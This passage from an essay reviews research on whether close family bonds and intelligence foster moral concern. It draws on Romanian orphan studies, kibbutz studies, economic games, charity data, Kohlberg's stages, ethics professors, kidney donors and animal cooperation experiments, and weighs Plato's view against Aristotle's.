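*The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* reports that among 40 kibbutz fathers, those whose children slept at home were more involved in their lives and more satisfied with being fathers. Only seven men preferred communal sleeping, all over 50. These findings give some support to Aristotle's view that people look after what they regard as their own, though fathers whose children sleep at home also have more opportunities to be involved, whatever they feel.

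### Children in Romanian institutions

Unlike kibbutz children, who had parents who loved them, children in Romanian state institutions often had nobody. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, starting in 2001, recruited 136 of these children from six institutions at an average age of about 22 months. Researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to trained foster families and which would stay in the institutions. They also followed 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families.

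Because the children who left were chosen at random, later differences between the two groups are unlikely to come from their genes or from staff picking the friendliest children for families. No kibbutz study chose children at random.

Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed the children when they were 12. Callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, are the emotional side of psychopathy, although many children who have them do not become psychopathic adults. A later review, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023), sets out the main results:

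- Children who had lived in institutions had higher scores on average than children who never had.
- The average scores of the foster care group and the group who stayed did not differ significantly.
- Children who stayed were 7.2 times as likely as those in foster care to score above a cut-off for high callousness.
- Foster care helped boys more than girls.
- Boys whose caregivers had responded well to their distress at 42 months were less callous at 12, which helped to explain why foster care worked. How warm the caregivers were did not.

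The figure of 7.2 probably depends on a small number of children. Humphreys and colleagues also used a cut-off two standard deviations above the average, which few children would normally exceed, and by that standard children with a history of institutional care were not significantly more callous than the rest. Adults who knew the children provided the scores, and a devoted foster mother may describe a difficult boy more kindly than someone less attached to him would.

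Other features of the trial probably made foster care look less effective than it was. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, many of the children who had at first stayed in institutions were living in some kind of family by about age 12. By then, the comparison was mostly between children who had joined a family early and children who had joined one late or not at all.

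The researchers followed the children until they were 16. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that those in foster care were less irritable at that age. This suggests that the benefits of a family lasted, but it adds little to the evidence on moral concern, because an irritable teenager may still care a great deal about other people.

### Attachment, neglect and intelligence

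Children in bad institutions lack more than someone to love. Few adults talk or play with them, their crying may go unanswered, and their intelligence often suffers. Foster care improves all of these at once, so we cannot tell from the Bucharest trial which improvement reduced callousness.

Lower intelligence is probably not the main explanation. Among Romanian children adopted by British families, those with the most callous traits at 15 had lower IQs on average. But in another analysis of the same group, callousness among those who had spent at least six months in an institution was not significantly related to cognitive impairment. It was related to being overfamiliar with strangers, a common problem in children who have never had a stable caregiver. Joseph and colleagues found that adolescents in foster care were more callous than those living with their birth families, even after accounting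 for IQ, mothers' education and several other differences. Within the foster care group, those with an insecure attachment to their foster parents were more callous than those with a secure one. Callousness could also cause some of the insecure attachment, since a callous teenager is harder to get close to.

The effects of neglect are harder to separate from those of a lack of attachment, but evidence from the kibbutzim helps. Children in communal houses had weaker attachments to their mothers on average, but they had plenty of food, company and attention during the day, and they did not grow up callous. In Bucharest, the lack of attachment came with severe neglect. A somewhat weaker bond may therefore do little harm to a child's concern for others as long as someone looks after the child well. The Bucharest trial also linked lower callousness in boys to caregivers who responded when they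 were upset. A failure to respond to distress can hardly be separated from a lack of attachment, because children become attached to the person who comes when they cry.

Neglect and loss may also make children callous by hurting them. Bowlby observed that young children separated from their parents are upset at first and may later become detached. Pasalich and colleagues describe a similar theory in which older children learn to switch off their feelings after abuse or neglect because the feelings are too painful. A child like this may have been capable of concern and stopped feeling it to protect himself. The reasoner at the station has never needed anyone and has no such pain to avoid, so we can't assume that growing up alone would affect it as it affects a human child.

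The trial with Romanian children is also weak evidence for or against moral rationalism. Toddlers cannot follow Kant's or Nagel's arguments, whether or not they are neglected, and a rationalist may say that neglect prevents a child from becoming a reasoner who could. The trial is better evidence about how concern usually begins in human beings.

### Attachment and helping

Attachment researchers expect secure children to be kinder, although a child can be very attached to its mother and have no interest in anybody else. *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* gives the usual explanation, that a child who can count on being looked after does not have to keep watching out for itself, so it can attend to what others need. It also describes the evidence as uneven and says researchers have not fully worked out how attachment leads to better social skills.

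In *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 50 studies with 24,572 participants. They point out that attachment and empathy may influence each other, because empathy can also improve a child's relationships. For example, a girl who notices that her father is tired and brings him a blanket makes it easier for him to be affectionate. Even a strong correlation between attachment and empathy would therefore not show that attachment came first.

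Fewer studies look at what children actually do. For *Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents*, Martins, Santos and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on helping, sharing and comforting, but only 16 of the 703 articles they found met their criteria. In *A meta-analysis of child-parent attachment in early childhood and prosociality*, Deneault, Hammond and Madigan (2022) argue that researchers need to combine the results of many studies and consider different types of kind behaviour separately. That seems sensible, because a child might share toys when a teacher insists on it, but comforting a crying friend when no adult is watching is much better evidence of concern.

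The finding that kibbutz children's attachments predicted their empathy four years later is more informative than a survey that measures both at once, because the attachment came first. But it doesn't prove that attachment caused the empathy. A sociable baby may find it easier both to bond with a caregiver and to make friends at five. Attachment also can't be all that matters, since many children who have lost or left their parents are as empathetic and kind as most children their age.

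### Whether Plato or Aristotle was right

The evidence somewhat favours Aristotle. Children seem to need a lasting bond with at least one person who responds to them, and without one, some become much less concerned about others. The Bucharest trial is the best support for this, but its average scores showed no significant effect. Close bonds do not appear to weaken wider concern, as Plato feared they would. On the kibbutz, children with secure bonds tended to be more empathic.

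Plato's plan still looks better than Aristotle would have expected. Several adults can share a child's care without neglecting the child, and an unrelated caregiver can provide the close bond a child needs. Kibbutz children were generous to their companions even though many had weaker ties to their mothers. If the nurses in Plato's nursery had each looked after the same few babies for years, the young guardians might have turned out quite well, but they would probably have loved their nurses more than the rest of the city.

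Nobody has tested the part of the plan that Plato thought most important, in which no parent knows her own child. These studies also provide little evidence about concern for outsiders. Plato wanted the guardians to treat one another as family, and the kibbutz toddlers who said "ours" were ready to defend their friends against the children from the next group.

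## Whether more intelligent people and animals care more about others

If intelligence tends to produce moral concern, then among people who had ordinary childhoods, the more intelligent should on average care more about others, and perhaps cleverer species should be kinder than less clever ones. Psychologists can measure intelligence fairly well, but they have no direct measure of concern. They count donations, watch people play games for money, or ask them about moral problems, and an intelligent egoist could appear caring on any of these measures.

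### When an egoist cooperates

In a game called the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 48, partner gets 48 | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
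| **You defect** | You get 50, partner gets 12 | You get 25, partner gets 25 |

Suppose Ruth, the egoist with the aspirin, plays a stranger once. If the stranger cooperates, she gets 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If the stranger defects, she gets 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, so she defects.

Now suppose that after each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Ruth's partner will cooperate until she defects, and will then defect for the rest of the game. If Ruth always cooperates, she can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If she defects from the start, she can expect 50 points from the first round and 25 from each of an average of three more, for a total of 125. She therefore cooperates, although she cares no more about her partner than before.

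Ruth may not know what kind of partner she has. If she cooperates in the first round, she loses 13 points if he always defects and gains 67 if he returns cooperation. Cooperating is therefore worth trying if she thinks the chance that he will return it is above about 16 per cent. When the chance of another round is only 50 per cent, she gains 21 points from a cooperative partner, and the chance that he will return cooperation has to be above about 38 per cent.

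Proto and his colleagues gave university students an intelligence test and divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group, without telling them how the groups were chosen. Each student then played many games with partners from the same group. When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, the two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group, while it stayed at around 40 per cent in the other. In all, 792 people took part in the experiments, some of which used other games or sorted people by personality.

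The lower-scoring students were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated. This won them two extra points but lost them many more later. When the chance of another round was 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Proto and colleagues also asked students whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and found no difference between the groups. The more intelligent students seem to have been better at looking after their own long-term interests, as Ruth would be.

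A single anonymous round removes this incentive. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* describes an experiment with that result. The language models that kept more points when they reasoned first behaved similarly. But a person may defect only out of fear that the other player will, so even a single round doesn't cleanly measure concern for others.

### Giving money to strangers

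The dictator game also removes the fear, because one player decides how much of some money to give a stranger who can do nothing in return. In *Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), 1,161 people in Spain each divided 10 euros this way and gave away about 3 euros on average. People who did better on a reasoning test gave slightly less, about 20 cents less for every seven extra correct answers out of 40 (roughly one standard deviation). Those who said a positive emotion such as empathy or compassion had moved them gave about 90 cents more than those who said they had decided rationally.

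Researchers looked for people in Tokyo who behaved like the perfectly selfish agent of economics textbooks. *In Search of Homo economicus* reports that 31 of 446 residents kept all the money in every round of several games. These 31 had high IQs and tended to deliberate before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish but acted on impulse. This is good evidence that an intelligent person can think carefully and still give strangers nothing, at least when small sums are at stake.

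Intelligent people may still have some goodwill that does not show in the usual version of the game, where giving costs the giver money. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, had 96 students in Rome make a series of decisions about money for themselves and a stranger, then gave them puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When giving cost the students money, the reflective ones, who usually answered correctly, gave away 8 per cent of what they could, and the impulsive ones, who usually chose the tempting answer, gave 12 per cent. When giving cost nothing, the reflective students gave 74 per cent and the impulsive students 64 per cent.

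So the reflective students preferred the stranger to have more money, but not at their own expense. A student who keeps 10 euros instead of giving it to another student may also reason that they are equally well off and that moving money between them does little good. The same student might give generously to someone who needed it.

Charitable giving is therefore more informative. Sweden used to test nearly every man for military service at 18 or 19, and its tax agency recorded donations to major charities between 2012 and 2015. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) combines these records for nearly 1.3 million men. It also covers voting, for a smaller number of men, and ownership of cars that run on cleaner fuels. The table shows how much the likelihood of each behaviour increases with each standard deviation of intelligence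 (15 IQ points).

| Behaviour | All men | Twin brothers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voted in the 2009 European election | 30% | 11% |
| Had an environmentally friendly car in the household | 14% | 13% |

Intelligent men are more likely to have had parents who gave to charity, which could explain why they are more likely to give too. So Elinder and Erixson also compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers, who had the same parents and usually went to the same school. The brother with the higher intelligence score was still more likely to give, and differences in income, education and family situation explained little of this.

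The study is large, and it relies on what people did rather than what they said. It is the best evidence that intelligence tends to go with concern for others. But becoming a regular donor takes more than concern. Donors also have to choose a charity and set up a payment, and more intelligent people may be better at doing what they already meant to do. Elinder and Erixson mention research by James, who found that elderly Americans give less to charity as their mental abilities decline. People can forget to renew a donation without caring any less about those it helps.

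A smaller survey of 581 Swedish men avoids this problem because the men rated their own altruism. More intelligent men gave themselves higher ratings, though intelligence accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, found no relation between IQ and the amount people said they gave (a correlation of 0.01) or the time they spent volunteering (−0.06). Its researchers acknowledge that most other studies have found one.

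If the link is real, it may depend partly on feeling. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes research in which more intelligent people reported helping others more often. They were also better at taking another person's perspective, felt more concern for people in trouble and thought of themselves more as moral people. These differences helped explain the link, which fits the view that intelligence extends a concern people already have. This support is tentative, because people who like to think of themselves as kind may overstate both their sympathy and their help.

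### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, thought that moral reasoning passes through up to six stages, always in the same order, and that each stage is a better way of reasoning than the one before. Someone who thinks the man should or should not steal might give reasons like these:

1. He should not, because he will go to prison.
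2. He should, if he wants his wife back more than he fears prison.
3. He should, because a good husband would.
4. He should not, because society would fall apart if people broke the law whenever it suited them.
5. He should, because laws exist to protect people's rights, and her right to live matters more than the chemist's right to his property.
6. He should, because anyone who did not know whether he was going to be the husband, the wife or the chemist would agree that her life comes first.

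Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning run from self-interest, through loyalty to a group, to something close to Kant's ethics, which fits a rationalist view of morality. More intelligent people tend to score higher on tests of this reasoning. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) used a written test in which people pick out the considerations that matter most in a dilemma. Adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability scored higher than new college students four or five years older, and their verbal ability seemed to explain this.

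A high score may therefore show mainly that a person recognises a sophisticated argument. In 1983 the psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked moderate and right-wing students to retake the test, answering as a left-wing radical would. Their scores went up, presumably because they already knew how to produce higher-scoring answers and not because they had become more moral. Defenders of the test reply that its scores still predict some things that verbal ability does not.

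Moral reasoning is somewhat related to conduct. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral thinking were less likely to offend again. The correlation was 0.20, which means moral thinking accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. For moral feelings such as guilt and empathy, the correlation was only 0.11. This is a difficulty for sentimentalists, who would expect feelings to matter more. But an offender who reasons well about morality may also be better at keeping a job or foreseeing that he will be caught, and either would make him less likely to reoffend.

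A better test is to improve people's moral reasoning and see whether they behave differently. Several programmes for young offenders try this through group discussion. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) retells the story of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag, which held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. The other young people in his group understood why he was upset, but pointed out that he had never considered the staff member's side. She was following the rules and had given him no reason to think she would take the photographs.

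*Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 20 studies of programmes meant to develop young offenders' moral judgement. Participants' moral judgement improved by 0.39 standard deviations compared with non-participants, a small to medium effect. The effect on reoffending was 0.03, which is practically nothing. Only two of the studies measured both outcomes, so the two results come mostly from different programmes. They still give little reason to think that a better understanding of morality is what young offenders most need.

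### Ethics professors and a class on eating meat

Offenders have troubles that might hide the effects of good reasoning. Professors of ethics have fewer such troubles, and their job is to think about morality. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed more than 500 American professors and compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about matters such as voting, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some answers against records.

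The ethicists behaved no better overall than the other professors. They often held stricter views, most clearly about meat. Sixty per cent of them thought it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, which was not reliably different from the 33 and 45 per cent in the other two groups. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students, and the ethicists were no more likely to reply. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books, which mostly philosophers borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects.

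All these professors are presumably intelligent, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of intelligence itself. The comparison tests whether extensive moral reasoning improves people who can already reason well. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists there did eat less meat. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than simply good, so an ethicist who discovers that everyone is doing wrong may conclude that she need not do better. If he is right, the professor who walks past the man on the station steps differs from her colleagues only in degree.

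Schwitzgebel expected ethics classes to have little effect on students either. He tested this with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher who compared reasoning to an escalator, in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion group. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

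Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. In a later study, all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched film from factory farms. The film did not detectably change how many students came to think that factory-farmed meat was unethical. Meat purchases fell again, and may have fallen more among those who had seen the film.

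These experiments show the effect of an argument better than the survey of professors does, because the researchers chose who heard it. They are good evidence that reasoning can extend concern, even to animals that cannot ask for a justification, but they do not show that it can create concern. Most of the students probably already disliked the thought of animals suffering, and the argument gave them a reason to connect this with their lunch, though it did not change most of their lunches.

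### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

A few people do far more for strangers than morality is usually thought to require. The psychologist Abigail Marsh studies people who have donated a kidney to a stranger. The operation is painful and carries a small risk of death, and the donor gets nothing in return.

*Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), by Marsh and colleagues, compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps us respond to fear, and it reacted more strongly to frightened faces. They were also better at recognising fear. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern. In 2018 Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and others compared how people's brains responded to their own pain and to watching a stranger receive painful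 pressure. They reported that in a part of the brain involved in feeling pain, the two responses were more alike in donors than in other people.

So donors seem to differ emotionally from other people, although the groups were small and the researchers tested them only after they had given the kidney. But in a 2023 study by Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and others, six kinds of unusual altruists reported *less* personal distress in emergencies than other people did. They differed most from other people in how much they valued others' welfare, including that of people they hardly knew. Most people become much less generous the less close they are to the other person, but kidney donors' generosity falls less.

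They also differ in some of their moral opinions. Paige Amormino and colleagues compared 61 donors with 58 similar people in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (2022). The donors agreed more strongly that we should help others impartially, wherever they live, but were no more willing to harm one person for the sake of several. Their answers seem to reflect strong concern for everyone more than a taste for calculation. The study does not show whether the donors came to believe in impartiality because it made sense of their feelings for strangers, or believed in it first and trained their feelings to follow.

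At least one kidney donor seems to have relied heavily on argument. Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor who had already given away most of his fortune, gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003 against his wife's wishes. He put the risk of dying from the operation at about 1 in 4,000, and reasoned that if he refused, he would be valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. Most people can follow this reasoning and still not donate a kidney. Kravinsky must have minded more than they do about valuing a stranger's life so little, and his ability to do the calculation does not explain why he minded more.

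### Pinker on the history of reason

Intelligence differs between generations as well as between individuals. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. The largest gains came on questions that require abstract thinking, such as what a dog and a rabbit have in common. A farmer in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a child today would say that both are mammals.

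In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that this also made people more moral. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Schooling and modern work have trained people to put aside their own experience and think in general terms.
2. Someone who thinks this way finds it easier to see her own group as one among many, and to imagine being in another person's place.
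3. This makes it harder to defend cruelty towards people of another race, sex or nation.
4. So the rise in abstract reasoning helped to bring about the decline in violence and the spread of equal rights after 1945.

Pinker borrows Singer's escalator and adds evidence that people have moved up it. For example, Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2008 that British children with higher IQs at age ten were, at 30, less racist and more in favour of women working. Pinker also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that students at universities with higher admission scores cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But Jones explains that players can cooperate in such games purely out of self-interest. The British study is better evidence, though educated people may be more likely to hide racist views from an interviewer.

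One objection to the idea that intelligence leads to moral concern is that some of the best-educated societies in history have planned mass murder. Germany led the world in several sciences in the early twentieth century. In January 1942, fifteen officials met at a villa in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and more than half of them had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who commanded one of the mobile killing units in Ukraine, had two doctorates. These men could think abstractly about people they had never met, and they used that ability to sort those people into categories, draw up timetables and estimate how many lived in each country.

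Pinker can answer that he is describing a tendency, and that fanatics took over Germany against the wishes of many educated people. The Nazis' racial theories were also full of bad reasoning. But the officials at Wannsee could reason well enough to see that a child from Lublin would suffer. They had decided that her suffering did not count, and abstract thinking helped them act on that decision efficiently.

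The timing is also a problem, because Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, long before anyone measured a rise in IQ. In Norway, scores began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s, but Norwegians did not become less tolerant as these men grew up, and the country introduced same-sex marriage in 2009. Abstract reasoning may have helped moral concern to widen, but so did wealth, safer lives, novels and contact with strangers. Because all of these changed together, historical evidence cannot separate their effects the way the comparison of Swedish twins separated intelligence from family background.

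### Helpful monkeys and solitary octopuses

Species differ from one another in brain size and social life even more than people do. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Judith Burkart and colleagues used this variation to study which primates would get food for others in their group without being begged or threatened. They tested 24 groups from 15 species, including human children, with a sliding board that held food. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the rest of its group, but could not reach any itself while holding the handle.

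How much a species shares the care of its young was by far the best predictor of helping. Brain size did not predict it. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose fathers and older siblings carry the infants, often pulled food in for the others. Chimpanzees, whose mothers raise their young mostly alone, rarely did, although their brains are dozens of times larger. Human children helped a great deal, as expected in a species whose grandmothers, siblings and neighbours have usually helped raise babies.

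This supports Darwin's suggestion that concern for others grew out of care for the young. The comparison of 15 species is weaker evidence than it sounds, because marmosets and tamarins are close relatives and probably inherited shared care from the same ancestor. The test also involves food, over which chimpanzees compete fiercely. In experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, young chimpanzees handed back things a person had dropped, without a reward. Chimpanzees may be more willing to help than Burkart's test suggests, but still less willing than they would be if intelligence were enough.

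Octopuses are a more extreme case. They have about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog, and can open jars, find their way through mazes and escape from aquariums. A mother guards her eggs but dies around the time they hatch, so her young never meet a parent. Most octopuses then live alone, and many will eat a smaller octopus. They are the real animals most like the reasoner at the station, and researchers have not shown that they help one another.

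Octopuses show that an animal can become good at solving problems without becoming kind. But they cannot follow an argument about whose interests matter, so they don't show whether an animal that could reason about morality as well as a human philosopher would become kind. Octopuses are also not all complete loners. Some in Jervis Bay, Australia, live close together, though they sometimes throw shells and silt at their neighbours.

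### Rats that free their companions

Rats are less clever than chimpanzees but live in groups. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put pairs of cagemates in an arena, with one rat shut in a narrow plastic tube. The door was hard to open, and nobody trained the free rat to do it. Over twelve days, 23 of 30 rats learned to let their companion out, while only 5 of 40 learned to open the door when the tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both and usually left some of the chocolate for their companion.

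The researchers thought the rats were responding to their companion's distress. Alan Silberberg and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the rats only wanted company. In their version, the trapped rat escaped into a separate compartment, and free rats did not learn to open the door unless they had first learned that opening it brought them a playmate. Bartal's rats had kept opening the door when it led to a separate compartment, but they had already learned to open it by then. In 2020, however, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats would learn to release a companion from a pool of water even when the two could not meet afterwards.

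The desire for company therefore cannot explain all of it. But a rat might open the door to stop a noise or smell that upsets it, in which case it would be acting out of personal distress rather than concern. Helpful behaviour does not require much feeling. Some ants will dig out a trapped nestmate and bite through the thread that holds it, and few people think they do so out of sympathy.

Two later experiments make it likely that feeling affects whether rats help each other. Bartal and colleagues gave some rats a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they remembered how the door worked, but they mostly didn't free trapped companions. In the other experiment, white rats freed unfamiliar white rats but not unfamiliar black-and-white ones, unless they had shared a cage with a black-and-white rat. White rats that had grown up only among black-and-white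 rats freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones.
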